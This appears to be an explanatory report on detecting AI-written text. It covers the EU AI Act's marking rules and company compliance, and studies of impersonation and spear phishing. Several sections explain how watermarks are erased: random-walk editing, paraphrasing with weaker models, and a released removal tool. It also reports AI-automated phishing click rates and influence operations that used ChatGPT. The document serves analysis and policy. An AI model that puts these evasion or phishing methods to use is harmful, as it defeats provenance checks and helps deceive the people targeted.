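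Pangram's results in the August 2026 study of published abstracts give a rough, newer estimate of the share of AI text in a different kind of writing. The detector flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts, but it would have missed some AI text, so the true share was probably higher. If it caught AI-assisted abstracts at the same rate as fully generated ones (86.5%), the share would be about 17%. If it caught them at the lower rate for older abstracts that Gemini had refined (64.4%), the share would be about 23%. Neither estimate accounts for authors who used a humanizer.

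Writers can distort these estimates too. The method will underestimate AI use if reviewers learn to delete "meticulous", and overestimate it if they pick up the word from AI text and use it themselves. A researcher can update the AI sample by prompting newer models, but reviews that were certainly written by humans become harder to find after 2022.

### The argument that any watermark can be removed

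In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) give the best-known impossibility result for watermarks. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker has two abilities.

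The attacker must be able to judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, if repeated often enough, can lead from any good answer to any other. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the provider uses.

The attack is a random walk through the possible good answers. Starting with a marked essay, the attacker replaces a few words at random and checks whether the essay is still as good. If it is, the attacker keeps the change, and if not, tries another. The process resembles shuffling a pack of cards by swapping two at a time. Much of the original order remains after a few swaps, but enough swaps remove all trace of it.

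In the same way, a long enough walk ends at an essay that is practically independent of the starting point, and therefore of the key that shaped it. The detector then flags it no more often than text that never had the watermark, which is to say at its false positive rate. In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − false positive rate)/2

This version divides by two because it assumes that the walk works only from texts of at least median quality. Under broader assumptions, the probability approaches 1 minus the false positive rate, or 99% for a detector with a false positive rate of 1%. The number of attempts grows when the walk is longer or when fewer edits preserve quality.

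The attacker has more freedom than a paraphraser because the essay's meaning can change. A student who wants a good grade can accept any essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes a different argument. The attack can't work where only one answer is acceptable, as in a set of equations with a fixed format, but the provider can't add a watermark there either.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news passages written by Llama 2, an open model, using a much weaker model to replace words. The average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version with a fixed list, both just below the cutoff for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack and rarely judged the original to be much better. But the reported score counted only strong preferences, so it could have missed many slight losses of quality.

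### Watermarks that outsiders can't see

In the same year, the cryptographer Miranda Christ and colleagues proved that a watermark can be "undetectable", though anyone with the key can still detect it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, defines the term to mean that nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the original using a realistic amount of computing, even if they choose each prompt after seeing the previous answers.

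This result concerns secrecy and quality. If the watermark made the text worse by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, that measure would reveal the watermark. The guarantee can't extend to an observer with unlimited computing power, who could in principle try every possible key. It also requires text with enough entropy, as *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) explains for a related design.

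An attacker couldn't learn an undetectable watermark by counting which words a model favours, because any such pattern would let someone without the key distinguish the marked model from the original. But an attacker can remove a watermark with the random walk without learning anything about it, so an undetectable watermark can still be easy to erase.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem also allows guarantees against limited editing, because a long random walk can go beyond any set limit on changes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines watermarks that should survive any change within such a limit and that nobody without the secret key can forge.

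### Testing the attacker's two abilities

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether real attackers have the abilities that the theorem requires. They used texts by Llama 3.1 with three watermarks, one based on ordinary green lists and two that take meaning into account. They edited the texts with seven methods, ranging from replacing single words to paraphrasing the whole document.

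To test whether the walks went far enough, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them repeatedly, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the walk had erased all trace of its starting point, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models solved the remaining cases. The original answer could still be identified even after 1,000 word replacements or 100 paraphrases of the whole document.

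The walks therefore made much less progress than the proof requires, which undermines the theorem's guarantee that the attack will succeed. The attack can still succeed, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original. A story, for example, can keep its plot while most of its words change. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the meaning-based watermarks from 74.7% of texts.

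An attacker may also be unable to turn some good texts into others without passing through bad ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time. Many of the versions in between would make little sense, so an attacker who rejects every drop in quality could never finish. Making larger edits or accepting temporary drops in quality might solve this.

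Judging quality was difficult as well. The researchers had people compare 795 edited texts with the originals, then tested how well automatic judges matched these people's judgments. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%. It was too expensive to use at every step, so the attacks relied on a cheaper one.

On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. Human reviewers found that many of the successful versions were worse than the originals, which reduced the success rate to 10.5%. An attacker who could watch the detector's score and stop at the best moment would have removed the watermark from 36.4% of texts, without accounting for quality.

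The 10.5% is an average over all the editing methods, including some that almost never worked, but a real attacker would use the best one. After the human review, the best method succeeded against 18%, 23% and 49% of texts, depending on the watermark. These figures are uncertain because reviewers checked at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method. The results count against the idea that removal is nearly certain, but a watermark that fails for about half of the texts would be little use against cheats.

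### Does quality survive in long or expert text?

None of these experiments tested specialist writing. Zhang and colleagues used short news passages, and *Sandcastles in the Storm* used prompts for pieces such as a 500-word news article. Its ten volunteer reviewers judged fluency, style, coherence and relevance. They had no particular reason to notice that an edit had changed a drug dose or the meaning of a contract.

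The risk of damaging a text grows with the number of edits. If each accepted edit has a 1% chance of causing lasting damage, only about 13% of texts are undamaged after 200 edits. If the chance is 0.1%, about 82% are. A longer document needs more edits to remove the same proportion of its watermark, and a document on an expert subject gives a weak judge more opportunities to accept a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a text should be easier than writing one, and that better models will therefore be better at judging quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, because they learn to produce plausible text and see few examples of drafts with corrections. The Harel-Canada tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may judge quality better. But an attacker with a model good enough to check expert work might not need the watermarked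 model to write it.

### What does removal cost?

The random walk can be slow. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, one step of document-level paraphrasing took 213 seconds, so 100 steps would take nearly six hours for a single text. An attacker might wait that long for a forged report, but not for each of thousands of product reviews.

Ordinary paraphrasing takes much less computing time because it doesn't try to erase every trace of the original or check each edit. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, five rounds of paraphrasing took about 36 seconds for a 300-token passage. The researchers also had a small Llama 2 model paraphrase watermarked text from a larger one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one round and to 26.4% after five. A weaker model can therefore remove much of a stronger model's watermark, at least from short news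 passages.

Writers can also avoid a watermark by using a model without one, which limits the effort they would need to spend on removal. The theorem is interesting only when the attacker's own models are weaker than the watermarked one, because otherwise the attacker could use them to generate a new text. As unmarked models catch up, fewer writers have a reason to remove a watermark.

Even a removable watermark can be useful against people who won't make the effort to remove it. Zhang and colleagues suggest using weak watermarks to keep AI text out of training data and to make cheating or misinformation less convenient.

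## What can provenance rules achieve if marks can be removed?

Rules that require AI companies to mark their models' text can make undisguised AI writing easier to trace, especially in bulk. They can't stop a determined writer from erasing the mark or using a model without one, so a text with no mark may still be machine-written. Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act.

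### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers develop AI systems and put them on the market, while deployers use them in their work. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format so that software can identify them as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as technically feasible".

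That condition matters most for text. An image file can carry a signed record of its origin as well as a watermark in its pixels, but any mark in a copied paragraph has to be in the words themselves. The Act sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider can probably comply by using a watermark that paraphrasing removes, as long as no practical technique would do better. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing, and the Commission's guidelines exclude source code.

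Deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that this doesn't automatically include ordinary marketing or letters to individual clients, but that public reports on health, consumer safety or the economy deserve a closer look. A broad exception also covers text that a person has reviewed, if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor checks it first.

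Students who hand in AI-written homework have no duty to disclose it under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and homework isn't published to inform the public. A school that wants disclosure has to make its own rule, and the Act helps only by requiring providers to mark AI-generated text.

The duties of deployers, and of providers of new systems, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus granted this extension (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

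### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't name any marking technique, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Six independent experts led its drafting, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate. Companies that sign the Code can show more simply that they comply with Article 50, while others must show it by other means.

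For most content, the Code requires at least two layers of marking, such as a watermark and digitally signed metadata (information stored with the content in a file). Free-form text needs only one layer, because metadata is lost when someone copies the text out of a chat window. Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Code's final version.

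The human reviews in the Chicago comparison of detectors averaged fewer than 200 tokens, so a typical fake review falls below the threshold. So do most social media posts. An examiner could in principle find a weak watermark by combining many short posts from one account, but only if the provider had chosen to mark them. The threshold makes sense for judging one text at a time, since even OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of 200-token passages. But it means losing some evidence that would be useful against automated accounts.

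The final Code makes logging optional, whereas the first draft required providers to keep logs or digital fingerprints of their output "where necessary". Searching a log can find paraphrases that a watermark detector would miss, so the change weakens detection. It also helps protect users' privacy, because providers don't have to keep a record of everything users ask a model to write.

The Code is less concrete about robustness. In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as a technique's maturity and its resilience to editing, and counts resistance to forgery under reliability. It calls existing techniques promising, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says that no technical solution currently meets all four of the Act's criteria. The Code therefore describes how companies can work towards meeting them.

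The Code also requires signatories to forbid users, in their terms of service, from removing the marks. This gives a company grounds to close an account but doesn't make removal harder. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Meyer says he objects to Claude's method of watermarking and isn't trying to help fraudsters.

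Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if detection is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations must get free, unlimited access. IPTC says the aim is to let the public check content. But the law firm PLMJ points out that the Code reserves less reliable kinds of detection for specialists, and gives watermarks in free-form text as an example.

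Currently, someone with a suspect text would have to try each company's detector in turn. This is slow, and every extra detector adds another chance of a false positive. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors interoperable. They can use a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, a shared detector run by several companies, a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that names the right detector, or something comparable. A signpost seems the least suitable for text, because anyone who can read it can also try to delete or copy it.

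According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, Amazon or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Article 50 still applies to these companies if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they have not committed to the Code's particular measures.

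### How the companies comply

The table shows the position in early December 2026, based on the companies' statements and on reports by Rijo and InfoQ (2026).

| Company | Text it watermarks | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; text from its API anywhere, if the customer turns marking on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
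| Google | Responses from its Gemini chatbots | Early testers of a detection portal announced in 2025 |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Customers can't turn the watermark off, but six of the older models may not produce it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

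Anthropic has released the detection service it announced in August only as a private preview. It says educational organisations can apply for access, but Freshfields does not list them among the groups with guaranteed access. A university could therefore apply, but a teacher or an accused student acting alone probably could not. Anthropic says it plans to expand access.

OpenAI's approach leaves more text unmarked. If a student in London generates an essay with ChatGPT, it carries no watermark by default because the UK is outside the EU. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, decide whether to turn marking on. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source. Its text detector is not on the public web, but anyone can use its tools for checking images and audio.

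Google was marking Gemini's text long before the law required it, and has released its text watermarking software for other developers to use in their own models. Meta's practice is less clear. The company has signed the Code and developed the text watermark TextSeal2, but this doesn't show that its chatbot uses the watermark. InfoQ describes signed metadata on Meta's synthetic media, but that wouldn't help identify a copied paragraph.

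OpenAI could have started earlier. *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, in The Verge, cites an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the company had had a ChatGPT watermark and a tool to detect it ready for about a year, but was divided over releasing them. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (2024) that the method was promising, but that "bad actors" could circumvent it and it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers.

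Companies also had a commercial reason to hesitate over marking text. Cloud Wars cites a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, and another in which 30% of ChatGPT users said they would stop using it if it had a watermark. The Verge reports only that some users would use it less. A company that was the only one marking its text risked losing customers to rivals. A rule for all providers reduces that risk, which may be the rule's most important effect. The risk could also explain why OpenAI has made marking the default only where the law requires it.

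In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public. Aaronson objects to the restrictions on detectors, and Ball makes a similar complaint. A company can fully comply with the marking rule while the recipient of a marked text learns nothing from it.

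Restricting access to detectors makes evasion and forgery harder. Companies could still give ordinary people some access without publishing a detector, for example by letting an accused student ask an independent body to run the test. The body could report the result once and refuse to test slightly altered versions of the same text.

### What the marks will miss

The largest gap is open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Anyone who runs the model controls how it draws each token, so they can leave the watermark out. The Act doesn't exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but a regulator can hardly enforce it against a student with a laptop. The final Code also softened its requirements for building marks into the models.

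A second model can remove the first one's watermark by rewriting the text, but it may add its own. If someone has Claude reword an essay by ChatGPT, the new version should carry Claude's watermark, and an examiner who could query all the companies' detectors at once would still find a mark. Such interoperable detection would therefore push evaders towards unmarked models and humanizers. Humanizers may also fall under Article 50, but they have little reason to comply.

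Readers may also mistake a missing mark for proof of human authorship. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns that marks and detectors can create false confidence in content that appears genuine. The effect could be worse for text than for images because so much text goes unmarked.

Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays, 240 of them with watermarked models. Students hand in 160 of these unchanged and rewrite the other 80. If a detector finds 95% of the unchanged essays and 17% of the rewritten ones, it catches about 166 of the 300 AI essays. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags seven of the 700 human essays. Of the 827 essays that pass, AI wrote 134, or 16%. A negative result is therefore useful, because it lowers the chance that AI wrote an essay from 30% to 16%, but it is far from proof that a human wrote it.

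Marks can also mislead when a detector finds them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release may carry a mark if a communications team has Claude clean it up or translate it, even though the team wrote it. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that such marks will stigmatise ordinary uses of AI. CREATe reports that some users argue Anthropic is going further than the Act requires.

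The objection is stronger for translation, where a person supplied all the ideas, than for proofreading, which rarely leaves a detectable mark. The stigma also depends on what people think a mark means. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that Claude's watermark is much narrower than the news coverage suggested. An early draft of the Code would have required deployers to label "AI-assisted" and "fully AI-generated" content differently, but an examiner could not have used any current text watermark to determine which label was right.

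### Why marking can still be worth it

Many people who use AI don't try to hide it, even when it would be easy. In the August 2026 study of published abstracts, Pangram missed nearly all the humanized ones, so most of the authors it caught had probably not used a humanizer. Some peer reviewers left "meticulous" in their reports when they could have deleted it in seconds. More people may hide their AI use once detection has consequences, but some will always be careless or in a hurry.

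A watermark also has an advantage over a style-based detector when someone publishes AI text in bulk. Suppose a website posts 1,000 long articles by a watermarked model and rewrites 900 of them thoroughly enough to remove the watermark. At a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, a watermark detector would flag about 95 of the 100 unchanged articles and nine of the 900 rewritten ones, for a total of about 104. It would flag about ten on a site with 1,000 human-written articles. The first site would therefore still stand out, provided that the false positives don't have a common cause, such as a shared page template.

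The Code's access rules suit this use well, because they give researchers, journalists and regulators free detection with no limit on volume. These groups could measure how much of a propaganda network's output came from a particular company's model, or how quickly AI text is spreading among product reviews that are long enough to be marked. Investigators could learn from the watermark which company to ask, but not which customer generated the text.

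Rewriting is also less of a problem when companies use watermarks to keep AI text out of their training data, because nobody has much reason to remove a watermark just to get past the filter.

### How China and California differ

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require a visible label in many cases. In text, this label can appear at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, while watermarks are only encouraged. Online platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and tell readers when they find it. If they find only other signs of AI, they must label the content as suspected AI output.

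Readers can see a visible label without a detector, which solves the problem Ball describes. But it is the easiest mark to remove, since anyone can delete a sentence. Metadata is also lost when text is copied. China's measures ban malicious removal and forgery of labels. They let a user ask for output without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The EU's Code leaves this kind of record optional.

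California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems create and to offer a free public detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. Lawmakers postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. The United States has no federal watermarking requirement, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. An American teacher may therefore benefit from Anthropic's decision to mark text everywhere, but not from OpenAI's European rollout.

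California's law leaves out text. This avoids the hardest technical problems, and a public detector is easier to justify when its results are more reliable. But it also means the law does nothing about essays, reviews or written propaganda.

### What institutions can fairly do with a score

A school, publisher or conference can fairly use a detector's score to decide which texts to look at more closely. But even if the detector is very accurate on average, the institution should not punish anyone without also having evidence about how that person wrote the text.

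In an earlier example, a detector flagged 90 AI essays and 99 human ones, because AI had written only 1% of the essays. Suppose the school now asks every flagged student for a version history, the record of changes that a word processor keeps. If 90% of the honest students and 10% of those who used AI can show a convincing one, 98 students pass, nine of whom used AI. Of the 91 who fail, 81 used AI. Accusing only the students who fail raises the share of correct accusations from 48% to 89%.

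That may be enough to justify a serious conversation, but one in nine of the remaining suspects is innocent. Some honest students write by hand or lose their files, and some cheats retype a chatbot's answer to create a believable edit history. A short interview about the essay would add evidence. A school should require more of this evidence for more serious penalties.

An institution can test a detector on its own archive before using it. If a university runs 3,000 essays from before ChatGPT through a detector and it flags none, the true error rate on such essays is probably below 0.1%. This is much more informative than a company's figure for writing in general. The test should include enough work by second-language students to show whether the detector flags their work at a different rate, because the size of any bias varies so much between detectors.

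A school can check every essay, or a random sample, so that teachers' prejudices don't determine who risks a false flag. It should also tell students in advance which uses of AI it forbids, because a detector can't distinguish a banned use from a permitted one.

A journal that allows authors to polish their prose with AI can't use a style-based score to enforce a ban on generated text, because detectors flag much of the polished writing too. Editors would do better to penalise faults they can verify, such as invented references, altered quotations or data the author can't produce. These faults are serious whether or not AI caused them, and an author can respond to an accusation with evidence.

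Book publishers have a legal reason to ask authors whether they used AI. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the US Copyright Office doesn't protect text created solely from prompts and requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content. The law firm expects that a watermark could become part of the evidence in an authorship dispute. A publisher that found one could fairly ask the author for drafts and an explanation.

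Conference organisers often need to know how common AI use is before they decide what to do about it. They can estimate the share of AI text across all peer reviews without accusing any reviewer. An editor assessing an individual review can ask the reviewer to defend a specific criticism, and give little weight to a review so generic that it would fit any submission.

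## Can detection protect people from being impersonated in writing?

Detectors offer little protection against impersonation because they estimate whether a machine wrote a message, and the recipient needs to know who sent it. Checking the sender's address or calling the supposed sender is a more direct way to find out, though impostors have ways around these checks too.

### What "AI wrote this" leaves open

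An impostor can imitate a real person, invent a person, or pose as an institution. A real person can deny having sent a message, and their earlier writing can be compared with it. An invented journalist has no real past, and no real person will complain that their name was stolen. A bank or police force has no single writing style, because many employees write for it, but it has a public phone number and web address.

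Knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't settle any of these cases. Suppose an official's office sends 1,000 genuine emails, 400 of them drafted with AI, and impostors send ten fakes, nine of them written by AI. Even a perfect AI detector would flag 409 emails, only nine of them fake, and miss the tenth fake.

Long before chatbots existed, officials signed letters their aides had written. A letter is genuine if the official approved it, no matter who or what wrote it.

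### Officials, agencies and journalists who weren't

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often to other current or former officials. The activity dates to at least 2023, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025). The impostors have posed as state officials, members of Congress, and White House and Cabinet-level officials, and have also contacted officials' relatives and friends.

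The impostor briefly discusses a topic the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal. Later requests may include a login code, a copy of a passport, a wire transfer or an introduction to someone else. The FBI describes the voice messages, but not the texts, as AI-generated, so a text detector may have had no AI-generated text to detect. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) reports that an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted foreign and US officials.

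Scammers pose as institutions on a much larger scale. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or about $26,000 per complaint. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams of all kinds in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026). These figures don't measure how much of the fraud involved AI-written text. The scammers in the FBI complaints mostly made first contact by phone, where a text detector would be no use.

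The best-documented invented people are seven journalists from an Iranian campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the campaign in October 2026 and called it "Bogus Bylines". Its operators used the seven identities to publish or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare pitches to editors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) names one of the seven as Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed freelancer whose column about the war with Iran appeared in a small Florida newspaper.

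A detector might have flagged that column, but the editor would only have learned that a freelancer used ChatGPT, which many real freelancers do. OpenAI had better evidence, which an editor doesn't see. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran and connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), and most of their prompts were in Persian.

The same report describes the Social Research Center, a Russian front organisation in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, wrote much of its published research. An accurate detector would have classified their work as human-written, and a reader might have taken that as a sign that the center was genuine.

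These operations reached people mainly by relying on the credibility of others. OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established outlets appeared to reach a wider audience than fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Iranian operators' AI-written comments attracted few likes or replies, while one outlet that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

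### How well does AI-written phishing work?

Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a link or revealing information, and spear phishing tailors the message to its target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested four kinds of email on 101 participants. Ordinary spam had a click rate of 12%, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. The 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, identifies the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

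With about 25 people in each group, chance alone could move a rate of 54% by almost 20 percentage points in either direction. The experiment shows that personalised emails far outperform spam, but it is too small to show that AI and experts write them equally well.

A much larger experiment found a clear gap between them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. For the personalised emails, the AI and a senior researcher both used public web pages about each target.

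| Email | Delivered to | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but the groups weren't comparable. Only people with public information online could receive a personalised email, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. A fairer comparison uses the smaller control groups of people who had public information but received a generic email. Their click rates were 5.6% to 7.6% for the AI-written email and 3.3% to 6.1% for the human-written one, depending on how much information was available. Averaged across the groups, AI personalisation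 raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 over the generic AI email and 2.1 over the generic human one. These ratios are rough because each control group had only about 100 people.

The click rates may also differ from those in a real attack. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have made them more careful. *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, where some of the researchers work, argues that real click rates would probably be higher, partly because the study used only simple, locally run models. But the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

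A human wrote the most successful emails, and a perfect AI detector would have let all of them through. AI's advantage for an attacker is its low cost. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, while the researcher had seven minutes for each target. At these click rates, each click took about 30 cents of computing for the AI and about half an hour of work for the human. Blocking AI-written email would therefore make mass personalisation more expensive, but it would also block every honest sender who drafts with a chatbot.

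Recipients may do better to ask whether a request makes sense than whether it sounds machine-written. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with varying amounts of detail about their jobs. The workers said they would open the link in 31.9% of answers when the email mentioned only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it could also use a coworker's name and a shared project. They were answering a survey and knew the emails were fake, so these rates don't predict real clicks.

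When the workers explained what made emails more or less convincing, their comments on writing style were split, with 152 positive and 174 negative. But 58 of the 62 comments about the channel gave it as a reason for doubt, for example because a real request would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams. This clue works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

### Comparing a message with a person's own writing

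Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Software compares the disputed message with the supposed author's known writing, preferably of the same kind, using stylometry or a neural network trained on pairs of texts by the same author and by different authors. If the two differ more than texts by one person usually do, the software rejects the match.

An AI detector, by contrast, compares the message with human and AI writing in general. The two tests can therefore disagree, but even flawless versions of both would leave an important gap:

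| Message | AI detector | Authorship verification |
|---|---|---|
| The named person typed it | Human | Match |
| The named person had a chatbot write it | AI | No match |
| An impostor typed it | Human | No match |
| An impostor had a chatbot write it | AI | No match |

The second and fourth messages get the same results, although one is genuine and the other is fake.

Real verification is far from perfect. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can imitate the personal styles of 400 ordinary authors. Each model wrote its own version of an author's text from a summary, with either five samples of that author's writing or none. A verifier then judged whether the same person had written the AI version and the original. On pairs of human texts, the verifiers were right 88% to 91% of the time. The table shows the range, across the models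 tested, of how often they accepted the AI versions as the original author's work.

| Kind of text | With writing samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models still struggle with informal personal writing, and the blog results support this. The email results may tell us more about the verifier than about the models. It accepted about 85% of emails by models that had never seen the person's writing, so it can't have accepted them mainly because they imitated the person's style well. Each AI email had the same content as the original, which probably made the two look alike to the verifier. An impostor who knows what the victim is working on could exploit the same weakness.

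Wang and colleagues also ran GPTZero on the texts. It flagged at most 0.8% of the human originals, about 83% of GPT-4o's email imitations and about 46% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. An AI detector can catch many imitations that a verifier accepts, but this helps only if the person being impersonated doesn't use AI to write email.

Even the verifier's accuracy on human writing is too low for routine use. If it wrongly rejected one genuine email in ten, someone who receives 50 a day would get five false alarms. The verifier is better suited to a dispute over a single long document, where an examiner has time to collect comparable writing and consider other evidence.

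Text from a model trained on one author's books can be much harder to detect than text from a model given only a prompt with instructions and samples. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with professionally trained writers at imitating 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models had only received prompts. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts found its imitations more faithful than the human ones. Detectors flagged 97% of the texts from prompted models but only 3% of those from the models trained on an author's works.

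Novelists are more exposed to this kind of impersonation than most people, because few private people have published that much writing. The passages were also literary prose of up to 450 words. Fooling a reader of fiction is different from fooling a colleague who knows what the supposed sender did yesterday.

The models in both studies are now old. When newer models copied an author's style in Epoch AI's test, Pangram still detected most of their output, probably because Epoch AI gave the models samples and didn't retrain them. The test covered only AI detectors, so it didn't measure how often the newer models would get past authorship verification.

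### Why short messages are the hardest case

The FBI's example of an opening message from a fake official is little more than "let's schedule a Signal call" and a number. A message this short gives a style-based detector too few words to average over and a verifier almost no style to compare. The texts in Wang and colleagues' study were many times longer.

A watermark can't help with a short message either. In the green-list test, a text of T tokens can reach a z of at most √T, when every token is green. A 15-token message can therefore score at most 3.9, below the usual cutoff of 4. The EU's Code of Practice also doesn't require a watermark in such a short text. Searching a provider's log is no better, because thousands of people may have asked for nearly the same sentence.

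The real official might have sent exactly the same words, and no analysis of the text can distinguish a genuine message from an identical fake. The evidence of impersonation is in the phone number. A longer conversation would provide more text to analyze, but by then the target may already have sent the login code.

### Checks that don't depend on the wording

**Sender authentication** checks whether an email came from the domain in the sender's address, the part after the @ sign. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail (a standard called SPF), and the sending server can add a cryptographic signature for the domain (DKIM). Under a third standard, DMARC, the recipient's mail system checks that the email passes at least one of these tests for the domain in the visible "From" line. The domain's owner can ask that system to reject mail that fails.

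This stops a stranger from using a ministry's exact address, but not from registering a similar one and authenticating it correctly. Look-alike addresses fool people even when they imitate a police force's. The FBI (2025) has warned of copies of its website for reporting internet crime, with slightly altered addresses.

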